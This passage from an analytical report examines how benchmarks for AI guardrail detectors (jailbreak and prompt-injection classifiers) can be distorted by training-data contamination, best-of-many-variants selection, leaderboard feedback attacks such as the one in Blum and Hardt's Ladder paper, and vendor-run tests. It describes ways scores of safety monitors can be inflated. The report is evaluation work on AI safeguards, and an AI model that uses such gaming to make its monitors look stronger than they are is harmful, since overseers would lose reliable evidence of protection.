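Error rates depend heavily on the kind of prompt, even among public prompts. Averaged over the detectors, the error rate was 8.9% to 27.8% on the JailbreakBench categories, which are mostly blunt requests, and 56.9% on jailbreaks that people had posted online. Both sets were public, so a difference of about 30 to 50 points can arise without any difference in availability. On the new prompts, error rates ranged from about 77% for requests framed as research to 97% for those framed as business.

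Separating contamination from difficulty would require prompts that differ in only one respect. Young could reword the public prompts while keeping each request equally blunt, and write new blunt requests on the same topics. If Qwen3Guard did much worse on these, familiarity with the public prompts would be the likely cause. He could also rewrite the public requests in the business style. If detection fell to about 30% on those too, the framing would explain the gap.

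Comparing BELLS-O's hand-written prompts with its published ones comes close to the first comparison. Qwen3Guard's detection rate was about 7 points lower on the hand-written prompts, compared with a 57-point drop in Young's test, and contamination may not account for all of the 7 points. Contamination therefore probably explains only a small part of Young's result for plain requests. However, most of Young's harmful public prompts are jailbreaks, and memorisation could matter more for those because people copy well-known jailbreaks from one collection to the next. Young's test also has a margin of error of about 8 points because it used only 145 new prompts.

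### How to audit the training data

Auditors can find contamination directly by comparing the test data with the training data. They usually start with fast comparisons, which detect only close copies, and then move on to slower ones.

**Exact matching.** The auditor removes trivial differences between texts, then looks for identical strings. Górski and colleagues converted all text to lower case and collapsed repeated spaces before comparing. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which deals with training data for models that interpret images, also strips punctuation and then computes a hash of each text. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical texts and practically never the same for different ones, so the auditor can compare very large collections quickly. Short messages can match by coincidence, which may be why the main filter in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* removed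 only exact matches of at least 40 characters. Exact matching misses a copy if even one word has changed.

**Near-duplicate search.** To catch edited copies, the auditor cuts each text into overlapping fragments, called n-grams, and counts how many two texts share. A common measure is Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = fragments in both texts / fragments in either text

Fragment size greatly affects the measured similarity of short prompts. Suppose a test contains "how can I steal a car without getting caught" and the training data contains the same question about a van. With eight-word fragments, the similarity is zero, because each sentence has only two fragments and both include the changed word. With eight-character fragments, the sentences share 27 of 47 distinct fragments, a similarity of 0.57. The image-data paper uses eight-word fragments and a threshold of 0.8, which would miss this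 pair and is better suited to longer texts than to one-line harmful requests.

The auditor must then decide how much overlap to tolerate. The same paper's rules block a training set if at least 10% of items match exactly or at least 20% nearly match, and count it as clean if fewer than 5% match exactly and fewer than 10% nearly match. Those limits are too loose for ranking detectors. The leaders on BELLS-O's input test are about two points apart, so copies of a few per cent of the test items in the training data could decide their order.

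Someone also has to read the matches that a search flags. *LARK* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, compares 811 test problems in maths and science with 5,000 training problems. The search flagged 31 similar pairs, but on inspection none of them gave away an answer.

Near-duplicates are also harder to remove from guardrail data because developers deliberately pair harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic. A near-duplicate search can't distinguish a copied test item from the harmless half of such a pair. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* mentions a stricter rule that removed too many harmless Russian examples of this kind. These examples teach a detector not to react to the topic alone, so a very thorough clean-up could increase false alarms.

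**Embedding neighbours.** A paraphrase may share hardly any fragments with the original. To find it, the auditor uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. For each test item, the auditor looks up the most similar training example.

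*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector's training data with five benchmarks. The detector checks the actions of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. When the comparison covered only the users' instructions, at most 0.3% of each benchmark's items had a similarity of 0.90 or more to any training example. The average similarity between a benchmark item and its nearest example in the first part of the training data was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the benchmark. This is reassuring, because training examples in that part had a higher average similarity, 0.78, to their own nearest neighbours there.

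The descriptions of the tools were much closer. On one benchmark, about 29% of the items had a neighbour with a similarity of 0.90 or above. The benchmark may have leaked, or most e-mail tools may just have similar descriptions.

A similarity threshold also can't be carried over from one field to another. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) notes that cybersecurity texts look alike by default because they share so much vocabulary. The model's developers therefore raised their threshold to 0.8 and had a language model judge a sample of the matches, to separate real paraphrases from unrelated texts with the same jargon.

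**Retraining without the overlap.** An overlap does not necessarily improve the score, so Zheng and colleagues tested its effect by training their detector twice from the same starting point. One version used all 3,000 examples from the first stage of training. The other left out 186 examples that included a tool whose description had a similarity above 0.90 to the description of a benchmark tool. The table shows how many points each score rose or fell without those examples.

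| Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| ATBench | +3.1 | −1.6 |
| R-Judge | +3.2 | +2.1 |
| Average | +1.7 | +0.2 |

Accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on one when the overlap was removed. If the overlap had inflated the scores, most of them should have fallen, so similar tool descriptions probably don't explain the detector's good results.

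The team trained each version only once, so changes of two or three points could be due to chance in training. A third version with 186 random examples removed would have given some idea of how large such chance effects are. The comparison also doesn't cover the finished detector's second stage, which used 4,000 more examples.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most teams instead drop the overlapping items from the test. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, this changed F1 by at most 0.017 on a group of benchmarks. It is a weaker check than retraining, because what the detector learned from the copies may still help it on the remaining items, and those items may be easier or harder than the ones removed.

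Even a careful audit can miss copied test data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* searched more than 736,000 training texts but could not detect translated or disguised copies. A detector trained on the English originals of GuardBench's four machine-translated sets could therefore pass such an audit.

The larger obstacle is that all of these comparisons need the training data, which most developers don't publish. When Górski and colleagues compared their detector with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, they could check only their own training data for test items. They removed the test items they found there, but the competitors may have trained on some of the rest, which would put their own detector at a disadvantage. Without the training data, a neutral tester has to write new items and keep them hidden, or reword public ones and see which detectors' scores fall.

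## Gaming a leaderboard and the defences against it

A developer can inflate its detector's score without training on any test items. It can test many variants and report only the best, or adjust the threshold or prompt and keep whatever raises the leaderboard score. If the test has few safe items, as BELLS-O's pooled jailbreak sets do, the developer can also make the detector flag more items, because false alarms then barely lower F1. Developers normally work by trying variants and keeping the best, so they can inflate a score without meaning to cheat.

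### The best of many variants

Any detection rate measured on a sample of prompts has a standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For a true rate p and n harmful prompts, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

BELLS-O's input set has 1,100 harmful prompts, so the measured rate for a detector with a true rate of 93% has a standard error of 0.77 points. Suppose a developer makes 20 variants, all with a true rate of 93%, and reports only the highest score. If their errors are independent, that score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true rate by chance, which puts it at about 94.4%, or 1.4 points too high.

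The top three models on that test are Qwen3Guard at 94.9%, gpt-oss-120b at 93.5% and Ministral 3B at 92.9%, a spread of two points. The lucky variant would rank second, although its true rate is about the same as Ministral 3B's measured rate.

Variants of one detector share most of their training, so they tend to fail on the same prompts. If the correlation between any two variants' errors is ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table gives the gain in percentage points.

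| Variants tested | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Waibl and colleagues' published disagreement counts imply correlations of 0.44 to 0.70 between Qwen3Guard's errors and those of its four closest rivals. The errors of a single detector's variants are probably more correlated than that, so a realistic gain from 20 variants is 0.8 points or less. A gain of 0.8 points is about nine prompts, which is still more than the gap between second and third place.

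Luck affects the measured false-positive rate too, since the set has only 300 harmless prompts. A variant that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300. Among 20 such variants with independent errors, the chance that at least one flags none is about 63%.

If the variants differ in quality, picking the highest scorer also tends to pick a better detector, and that part of the gain is real, but the rest would disappear on new prompts. McNemar's test doesn't correct for this inflated gain when the tester sees only the winning variant, because the calculation assumes that it was the only one tried.

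### Exploiting feedback, and the Ladder

Repeated feedback can produce much larger false gains than picking a lucky variant. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle gives entrants the test items without the labels, and they submit lists of predicted labels. A public leaderboard scores each list on part of the test set, while the final ranking uses the rest. For a task with two labels, the attack works like this:

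1. Submit k random lists of labels.
2. Keep the lists that score better than chance.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With n items on the public leaderboard, the final list beats chance by an amount that grows with √(k/n), although the entrant has learned nothing about classifying new items. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 4,000 public items and 8,000 held back. The combined list did much better than chance on the public items but no better than chance on the held-back ones.

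Their remedy, the Ladder, reveals less about each submission. It works with error rates, so lower is better, and uses a step size η:

1. Start with the entrant's displayed error rate, R, at infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If that rate is below R − η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new R.
4. Otherwise, display the old R again.

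With a step size of one percentage point, if the first submission has an error rate of 7.2%, the leaderboard displays 7%. A second submission with 6.3% doesn't beat 7% by a full point, so the display stays at 7%. A third with 5.8% does, so the display changes to 6%. The entrant can't tell from the display whether the second submission was slightly better or slightly worse than the first, and the attack depends on that information.

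A second version of the algorithm sets the step size itself. It requires an improvement larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference in errors between the new submission and the best earlier one. For yes-or-no verdicts, this comes to roughly

(b − c)² / (b + c) > 1

where b is the number of items that only the new submission gets right and c the number that only the old one does. This is McNemar's statistic without its small correction, and with a low bar. If two versions of a detector disagree on 30 prompts, the new one has to win by at least 18 to 12.

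Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But the guarantee is too loose to help with a detector benchmark of typical size. For 20 submissions and 1,100 prompts, it allows an error of about 30 points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. The Ladder did better in the simulated attack, where its bias stayed about as small as the gain from luck in picking the best of k random lists. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, so honest entrants lost little.

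However, a vendor with 20 equally good variants could still gain from the score the Ladder displays, because one of them may score higher by luck. Blum and Hardt also show that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n) for k submissions and n test examples, and the selection effect grows at the same rate.

In detector benchmarks, unlike on Kaggle, the tester usually runs the detector and the vendor submits no list of labels. The attack could still work in principle if a vendor submitted versions that reverse a few verdicts according to an arbitrary function of the text, then combined the reversals that raised the score. A tester might spot such code in a downloadable model but could not see it in a hosted service. More likely, a vendor would keep rewording its policy or moving its threshold after each score. The Ladder would slow this down, provided the tester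 knows which entries come from the same company. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

This kind of overfitting seems to be rare in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compared every submission's public score with its score on the private items, on which entrants got no feedback until the end. If entrants had been fitting their models to the public items, the public scores would have become higher than the private ones.

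Entrants mostly did not overfit to the public items. Public and private scores rose together in all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, and the organisers of that one confirmed a problem with how they had split the items. The top 10% of submissions showed slightly more sign of overfitting, but the effect was typically under one percentage point. Two further exceptions had very little test data, with a public set of 90 items in one and recordings from only seven people in the other. In a speech-recognition competition, entrants made 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public items, and the leading submissions tended to score slightly higher on the private items than on the public ones.

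One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that an entrant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last is in effect running the Ladder voluntarily.

The result is only partly reassuring for detectors. Three of the four most popular accuracy competitions had more than 50,000 public items, while BELLS-O's input test has 1,400 and its BET jailbreak set is equivalent to about 155 independent prompts. Detectors also usually choose between two labels, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test set does less damage when there are many classes.

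Detector vendors also have more incentive than Kaggle entrants to overfit to the public items. A vendor can advertise the public score, whereas a Kaggle entrant who overfits risks losing the prize because the private items decide it. An effect of just under one point, which hardly matters in most competitions, could also reorder BELLS-O's top group.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where the public compares answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there without having to publish all the scores. They counted 27 from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere,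 whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

To measure the benefit, the team secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so there is no evidence of a real difference. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an entrant allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance even when the models are the same.

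The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in their main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique that appears to come from the organisers, objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of variance and mixes real differences between variants with luck. LMArena estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. For equally good variants, 11 points seems more plausible than 100, though both sides have a stake in the answer.

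LMArena's stronger argument is that the bias fades because new users keep voting on new prompts. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

This argument doesn't apply to a detector benchmark with fixed prompts. Repeated runs on BELLS-O gave almost identical results, so testing the winning variant again would repeat its lucky score. The bias lasts until the tester changes the prompts. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version of a model on the Arena leaderboard was the one available to the public. The vendor of a hosted detector could likewise serve one version to a tester and another to customers.

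### No documented case among detectors

None of the works cited here documents a vendor gaming a guardrail leaderboard. Waibl and colleagues ran the detectors in BELLS-O themselves, so vendors had no obvious way to submit many variants and withdraw the weak ones. Ministral 3B's suspicious early score came from the benchmark builders' choice of generator, not from anything its maker did. The closest example is Qwen3Guard's published average, which uses the better mode on each dataset, but the developers disclosed this, and the figure comes from their own report rather than a leaderboard.

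This is weak evidence that gaming doesn't happen. Singh and colleagues found most of the private testing by collecting data from the Arena over three months, and outsiders could easily miss the same practice among detector developers.

### Limits, logs and gated access

A limit on submissions reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it. If errors are independent, cutting the variants from 20 to three lowers the expected gain from 1.4 points to 0.7. Singh and colleagues recommend setting a public limit, such as three variants at a time per company, and permanently publishing every score.

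The published log is probably more useful than the limit. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 20 can discount it, and a tester can apply a stricter significance test. Both the log and the limit fail if a company enters under several names or has its own copy of the test.

BELLS-O's four datasets are on Hugging Face, but people need permission to download them. This makes the prompts less likely to end up in training data by accident and limits the spread of the harmful answers in the output set. But a vendor with permission can score any number of variants of its classifier on its own computers, with no log of the runs.

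A tester can also hold back half of the items for the final score, as Kaggle does. The developer then picks the best variant on one half, and the other half gives an unbiased estimate of its performance. However, with 550 harmful prompts in each half, the standard error rises from 0.77 to 1.1 points, so more detectors would tie.

None of these measures prevents over-flagging. To prevent it, the tester has to include plenty of safe items and publish the false-positive rate next to the detection rate.

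### How AILuminate hides and refreshes its prompts

MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, has built one of the more elaborate systems for hiding test items. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots' answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful responses in 12 categories. It doesn't rank detectors, but a detector benchmark could copy most of its procedures.

According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons divided them into practice and hidden sets. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists 12,000 prompts in each set and a public demonstration set of 1,200. Developers can practise as they like, but they may publish only results from the official test. MLCommons also keeps private the evaluator models that judge the official answers, although developers can have them score answers to the practice prompts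 online.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes further safeguards. Contracts forbid suppliers to license the same prompts to several parties, and the team avoided public sources. Developers may not tune a system to refuse whole topics from the hazard list, which is the chatbot equivalent of over-flagging. If a company advertises a system with its score, that system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested. Even accidental violations can lead to a permanent ban.

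Even hidden prompts become less useful over time. MLCommons (2026) describes a system, being built this year, that will replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between models. It draws on item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. After each change, the system will check the balance of categories and difficulty and commission new prompts to fill any gaps. Without these checks, a detector's score could fall just because the new prompts are harder.

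MLCommons supports its approach with ratings from BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks. AILuminate scores 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks rated. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but the AILuminate paper includes what appears to be an early version of the BenchRisk questionnaire, filled in for AILuminate. The rating therefore deserves some caution.

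Hosted systems are the main weak point. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every test call sends the prompt to the model's provider, which could store it. MLCommons sends its prompts through channels agreed with the providers, because thousands of harmful requests would otherwise trigger their abuse filters, but these channels may also make the test traffic easier to recognise. A detector benchmark has the same problem with hosted services such as Lakera Guard, but a tester can run a downloadable detector such as Qwen3Guard without sending the prompts to its maker.

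*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google pilot that runs outside testers' prompts on a Gemini model inside a secure computing environment, so that Google can't see the prompts and the testers can't see the model's weights. The same arrangement could work for hosted detectors, but the account comes from Google, which supplies both the model and the computing environment.

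### Secrecy and the checking of labels

Hiding the items also hides their labels, and many disputes about detector scores are about labels. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answer key and scoring thresholds secret but publishing its design, which covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They point to the US government's face-recognition tests, which keep the images secret but publish protocols and detailed results.

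For detectors, a published design would have to be very detailed. The 75% miss rate that Harsh and colleagues reported mostly reflects a difference in policy, but outsiders can work this out only because the sources, cut-offs and results for each dataset are public. If only the overall rates and a general description of the harms were public, the misses would look like a failure to detect danger. Readers also have to trust whoever holds a secret test set, which is harder when the holder sells a detector. Lakera, for example, sells one and keeps its PINT test set private.

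Independent reviewers could read a random sample of items under a confidentiality agreement. If they read about 215 items and disputed none of the labels, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.4% of all labels were disputable. That figure equals the gap between the top two systems on BELLS-O's input test. In practice the reviewers would dispute some labels, and the tester could then publish how much the ranking changes when those items are removed.

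A better compromise is for the tester to replace the prompts in batches and publish each retired batch with its labels and every detector's verdicts. Outsiders can then check the labels and rescore the detectors under their own policies, while the current prompts stay secret. But outsiders can't check a batch until it is retired, so a labelling error could distort the ranking for months before any of them found it.

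## Who runs the test and who pays for it

Three companies that sell detectors publish rankings that include their own products. Lakera (2024) runs PINT, a test for prompt-injection detectors, and lists Lakera Guard first. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* names the best tool in each of six categories, and Waibl and colleagues report that the company's own tools lead in most of them. GuardionAI publishes the *Prompt Security Leaderboard* and ranks its own detector, ModernGuard, first.

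The table sets these rankings beside three tests whose organisers have no detector of their own in the results.

| Benchmark | Organiser | Funder | Source of items | Organiser's product ranked? | Its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINT | Lakera | Lakera | Public data and Lakera's own attack database | Yes | 1st of 11 |
| AI Guardrails Index | Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI | Datasets that the company curated | Yes | 1st in most of six categories |
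| Prompt Security Leaderboard | GuardionAI | GuardionAI | Attacks in 30 categories | Yes | 1st of 4 with scores |
| Artificial Analysis comparison | Artificial Analysis | Partnership with NVIDIA, terms not stated | Three public datasets | No, but NVIDIA's are | – |
| GuardBench | European Commission's Joint Research Centre | European Commission, as employer | Mostly public datasets | No | – |
| BELLS-O | CeSIA | Unconfirmed | Mostly CeSIA's own | No | – |

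The three vendors name no sponsor, so the table assumes they paid for their own tests. The missing funding information for BELLS-O matters less than it would for a vendor's test, but a funder can also favour a particular detector.

All three vendors rank first in their own comparisons. This is probably partly selection, because a company whose detector came fourth would have little reason to publish the results. So ranking first is weak evidence that a detector is the best, even if the company ran the test honestly.

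The NVIDIA partnership is harder to judge. NVIDIA's detectors take up at least six rows in Artificial Analysis's comparison, counting each mode separately. The article doesn't say whether NVIDIA paid for the work or influenced the choice of datasets and detectors, and repeating the runs from the published prompts can't settle that.

Check Point (2025), a security company, announced in September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera, PINT's owner. If the sale went through, a larger vendor now controls PINT's private items.

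### Tilting a test without falsifying anything

A vendor can report every verdict accurately and still favour its own product through decisions that look routine.

The choice of categories can favour the company that runs the test. The AI Guardrails Index includes "competitor check", which covers mentions of a customer's business rivals. A tool called Competitor Check wins this category with a score of 0.67, but it is compared with a Google Cloud service that analyses the entities named in a text and is not really a guardrail product. Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) advertises that the company's competitor detector responds much faster than those of "industry giants". Some customers want this feature, but none of BELLS-O's 11 categories resembles it, and a win in this category counts as much towards being named "top performer" as a win on jailbreaks.

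The choice of items can matter more. PINT has 3,007 English inputs, some from Lakera's own database of attacks. Lakera promises never to train its detector directly on any of these inputs, but the promise would still allow training on other attacks from the same database. That could inflate Lakera Guard's score, as it did for Fomin's probe, and give it an advantage its rivals can't have.

Lakera could largely settle the question by publishing a score for each kind of item. It already tags its internal attacks separately from the public ones, so readers could then leave out the internal attacks and see whether Lakera Guard still came first.

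Rival products also change, and a vendor decides when to test them. In the February 2025 version of PINT's table, the scores come from different dates:

| Detector | PINT score | Test date |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 98.1% | June 2024 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 92.8% | February 2025 |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 90.4% | July 2024 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 84.3% | April 2024 |

This doesn't consistently favour Lakera, since Amazon had eight more months to improve its product, but Microsoft was still listed with a score from ten months earlier. Lakera also scored Meta's detector only on jailbreak detection and excluded its detection of indirect injections (those planted in documents) as out of scope. Because PINT hides some of its injections in long documents, Meta's detector may have missed some that it would otherwise have caught, but the exclusion may equally have prevented some false alarms.

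Thresholds can change a ranking completely. GuardionAI ran every product at medium to medium-high sensitivity, which it describes as usual in production. But products define "medium" differently, and their false-positive rates ranged from 0.3% to 16.3%. The last column of the table applies the published rates to traffic in which 1% of prompts are attacks.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 in the test | F1 at a 1% base rate |
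|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The published figures imply that between 55% and 59% of the test prompts are attacks. On this mix, a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 0.74, well above all three cloud services. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, Azure's product would rank above ModernGuard.

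ModernGuard catches far more attacks, and the cloud services may be that weak on these prompts. Goehausen and Sousa's method of matching false-positive rates before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from the settings. GuardionAI also lists detectors from Lakera, ProtectAI, Meta and Alibaba in fifth to eighth place without giving them any scores, so a hurried buyer could easily conclude that they lost.

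### How often authors' models win their own papers

The paper that introduces a new detector usually compares it with older ones, so the authors choose the rivals, the datasets and the settings. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show what can result, but they are far too few to estimate how often the authors' own detector wins.

In the Qwen3Guard report, the authors' model has the highest average on English prompts only because they use its better mode on each dataset.

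A few months later, a different team at the same company, Alibaba, ranked its own detector first. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares models on eight scores, some of them averages, covering ordinary prompts and answers, other languages, attacks, and answers that handle a risky question constructively. The team's 8-billion-parameter model comes first on seven of them and third on multilingual prompts, behind two versions of Qwen3Guard.

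The paper reports the score for every dataset, so readers can check which ones its lead depends on. The table shows the average F1 without two of them. One is an over-refusal set, which tests for false alarms on harmless prompts. The other is S-Eval, whose list of harms the team adopted as its own policy and whose data it calls a key foundation of its training set.

| Datasets in the average | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Best rival |
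|---|---|---|
| Prompts, all ten | 82.8 | 79.4 (PolyGuard) |
| Prompts, without the over-refusal set | 87.3 | 87.1 (PolyGuard) |
| Prompts, without the over-refusal set and S-Eval | 86.7 | 87.2 (PolyGuard) |
| Answers, all seven | 85.7 | 83.6 (Qwen3Guard 8B, strict) |
| Answers, without S-Eval | 84.9 | 85.9 (Qwen3Guard 8B, loose) |

Raising few false alarms is a merit, so there is no good reason to drop the over-refusal set altogether, but the lead of the authors' model on prompts comes mostly from that one dataset. The case for dropping S-Eval is stronger, because the rival models follow other definitions of harm and were presumably trained on less of its data. Without S-Eval, the authors' model no longer ranks first on answers.

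The settings also differ. The authors run their model with a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for answers. For consistency, they give GPT-OSS Safeguard the annotation standards they wrote for their own training data. Both detectors therefore follow the same policy, but it isn't necessarily the policy behind the test labels or the one that suits GPT-OSS Safeguard best.

The third paper is a counterexample, at least on accuracy. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts for its own detector, behind PolyGuard's 89.4, and second place on answers. The detector has only 0.3 billion parameters, and Fastino Labs, the company behind it, promotes its speed, reporting up to 16 times the throughput of larger detectors and a seventeenth of their latency. The company therefore still comes first on the measure it promotes. That seems a fair way to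 present a small model, and it shows that a vendor can report losing on accuracy when its detector has another advantage.

### The vendors' case

Vendors have good arguments for running tests themselves. One is that they see attacks early. Lakera's database includes attempts from Gandalf, its public prompt-injection game, and a benchmark that pools published datasets would include such attacks late or never. Vendors also know where detectors fail in practice. PINT contains harmless text that looks like an injection, and injections buried in much longer documents. Lakera says PINT's mix of attacks and harmless inputs closely follows what the company observes in real use, which an academic tester usually can't measure.

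Vendors also did some of this work before anyone else. Lakera scored its first batch of detectors in April 2024, seven months before GuardBench appeared. A buyer who ignored vendors' tests then would have had very little evidence to use.

Lakera released PINT's scoring code under an open licence, with examples for running other detectors, and anyone can use it on a different dataset. Part of the Gandalf data is public. Researchers and competing vendors can apply for access to the private items, which Lakera withholds so that nobody trains on them. The YuFeng-XGuard and GLiGuard models are also available, so outsiders can test them on new prompts.

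These arguments address different parts of the objection that a company with a stake in the result controls the test items, the rules and the runs. Open code addresses the concern about the runs fairly well, because a rival can check whether the harness calls its product correctly. Releasing the models helps even more, because independent testers can evaluate them without the vendor's benchmark. Access on request helps with the test items, but Lakera decides who gets it.

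The vendor's promise not to train on the test items is useful, but no outsider can verify it. Fresh attack data and experience of real failures make the test more relevant, but they don't answer the objection. They make the conflict of interest worse, because the vendor's detector has presumably learned from the same attacks and failures.

To use vendors' data without the conflict of interest, an outside tester could collect attacks from several vendors and score each detector only on attacks its maker had not supplied. Each detector would face a slightly different test, so the tester would have to compare any two detectors on the attacks that neither maker supplied. This would reduce statistical power somewhat, but it seems a much better use of Lakera's database than a ranking with Lakera Guard on top.

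### How a neutral score becomes marketing

Even when no vendor controls the test, vendors decide how to describe their results. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* accurately reported that IBM's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on the new GuardBench leaderboard. But the leaderboard has only 15 entries, and all six of IBM's made the top ten, along with four of the nine others.

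Other parts of the announcement fit the leaderboard less well:

| What IBM wrote | What GuardBench provides |
|---|---|
| It measures detection of harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreak attempts. | It has safe and unsafe prompts and answers. Its builders took the requests from jailbreak datasets but left out the jailbreak text. |
| The top four Granite Guardian models scored 86% and 85%. | Their average F1 scores are 86.4, 85.5, 84.8 and 84.3. |
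| The scores are across 40 datasets. | The average gives equal weight to six groups, four of which are translated prompts. |

The rounding is trivial, but the first row is more serious because a buyer worried about jailbreaks could take the ranking as evidence that Granite Guardian stops them. The announcement also promotes the models' ability to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers, and quotes an IBM researcher's claim that no other single guard model is so comprehensive, but GuardBench supports neither claim.

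The weighting also affects the ranking. Translated prompts make up two thirds of the average, and IBM does well on them. MD-Judge, an open detector, ranks eleventh overall but second on English answers, where it scores 85.9 and the best IBM model scores 86.2. If the average covered only English prompts and English answers, MD-Judge would rise to fifth, and IBM's lead over the best competitor would shrink from 4.2 points to 2.2.

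IBM overstated a good result in its announcement, but it would still hold the first four places, so its main claim stands. Granite Guardian also came third of 24 systems on harmful prompts in BELLS-O, which gives the claim some further support.

### What antivirus testing can teach

Antivirus companies and their testers argued about the same things years earlier. Many of them belong to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit that sets rules for how testers and vendors should behave. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires the people involved in a test to disclose what a reader would need to judge its results, but doesn't assess whether those results are right.

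The tester sends all the vendors concerned a plan at least five business days before the test. The plan states the purpose, methods, product versions, scoring, and where the malware samples will come from. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the tester doesn't have to agree.

A vendor can take a formal role in a test at no extra cost, but it must disclose any conflict of interest and any feature that interferes with accurate testing. It must also report any important difference between the tested product and the one customers receive, such as a version specially improved for the test, which AMTSO calls a "golden sample". In return, the vendor may check how the tester configured its product and publish a comment on the results. No vendor may change its product during a test to affect the outcome.

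The tester's final report must then state:

- who funded the test, and any conflicts of interest;
- the exact product versions, and how the tester obtained them;
- whether the party that commissioned the test supplied or chose the samples;
- any earlier exposure of a product to the samples, if the tester knows of it;
- which other services the tester sells to vendors.

Detector benchmarks could adopt most of this with little change. Artificial Analysis would have to explain what NVIDIA contributed. GuardionAI would have to mark its four missing results clearly, because including unfinished tests without marking them is unfair under the standard. A vendor of a hosted detector would have to declare whether customers get the same version as the tester. IBM would have had to try its best to link its announcement to a page with the test plan and the other vendors' comments.

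The standard also allows a tester to charge vendors to enter, and to offer previews of the results or a chance to dispute them only to paying clients. If only some vendors took part in disputes because of such limits, the tester must disclose this next to the scores. Readers can then see the unequal treatment, but it still affects the scores.

These rules led to a lawsuit in September 2018, when the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three of its vendor members, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that NSS Labs accused all four of organising a boycott, and accused the vendors of using licence terms to stop it from buying their products for public tests. NSS Labs also objected to the advance notice, which it compared to giving vendors the answers before an exam.

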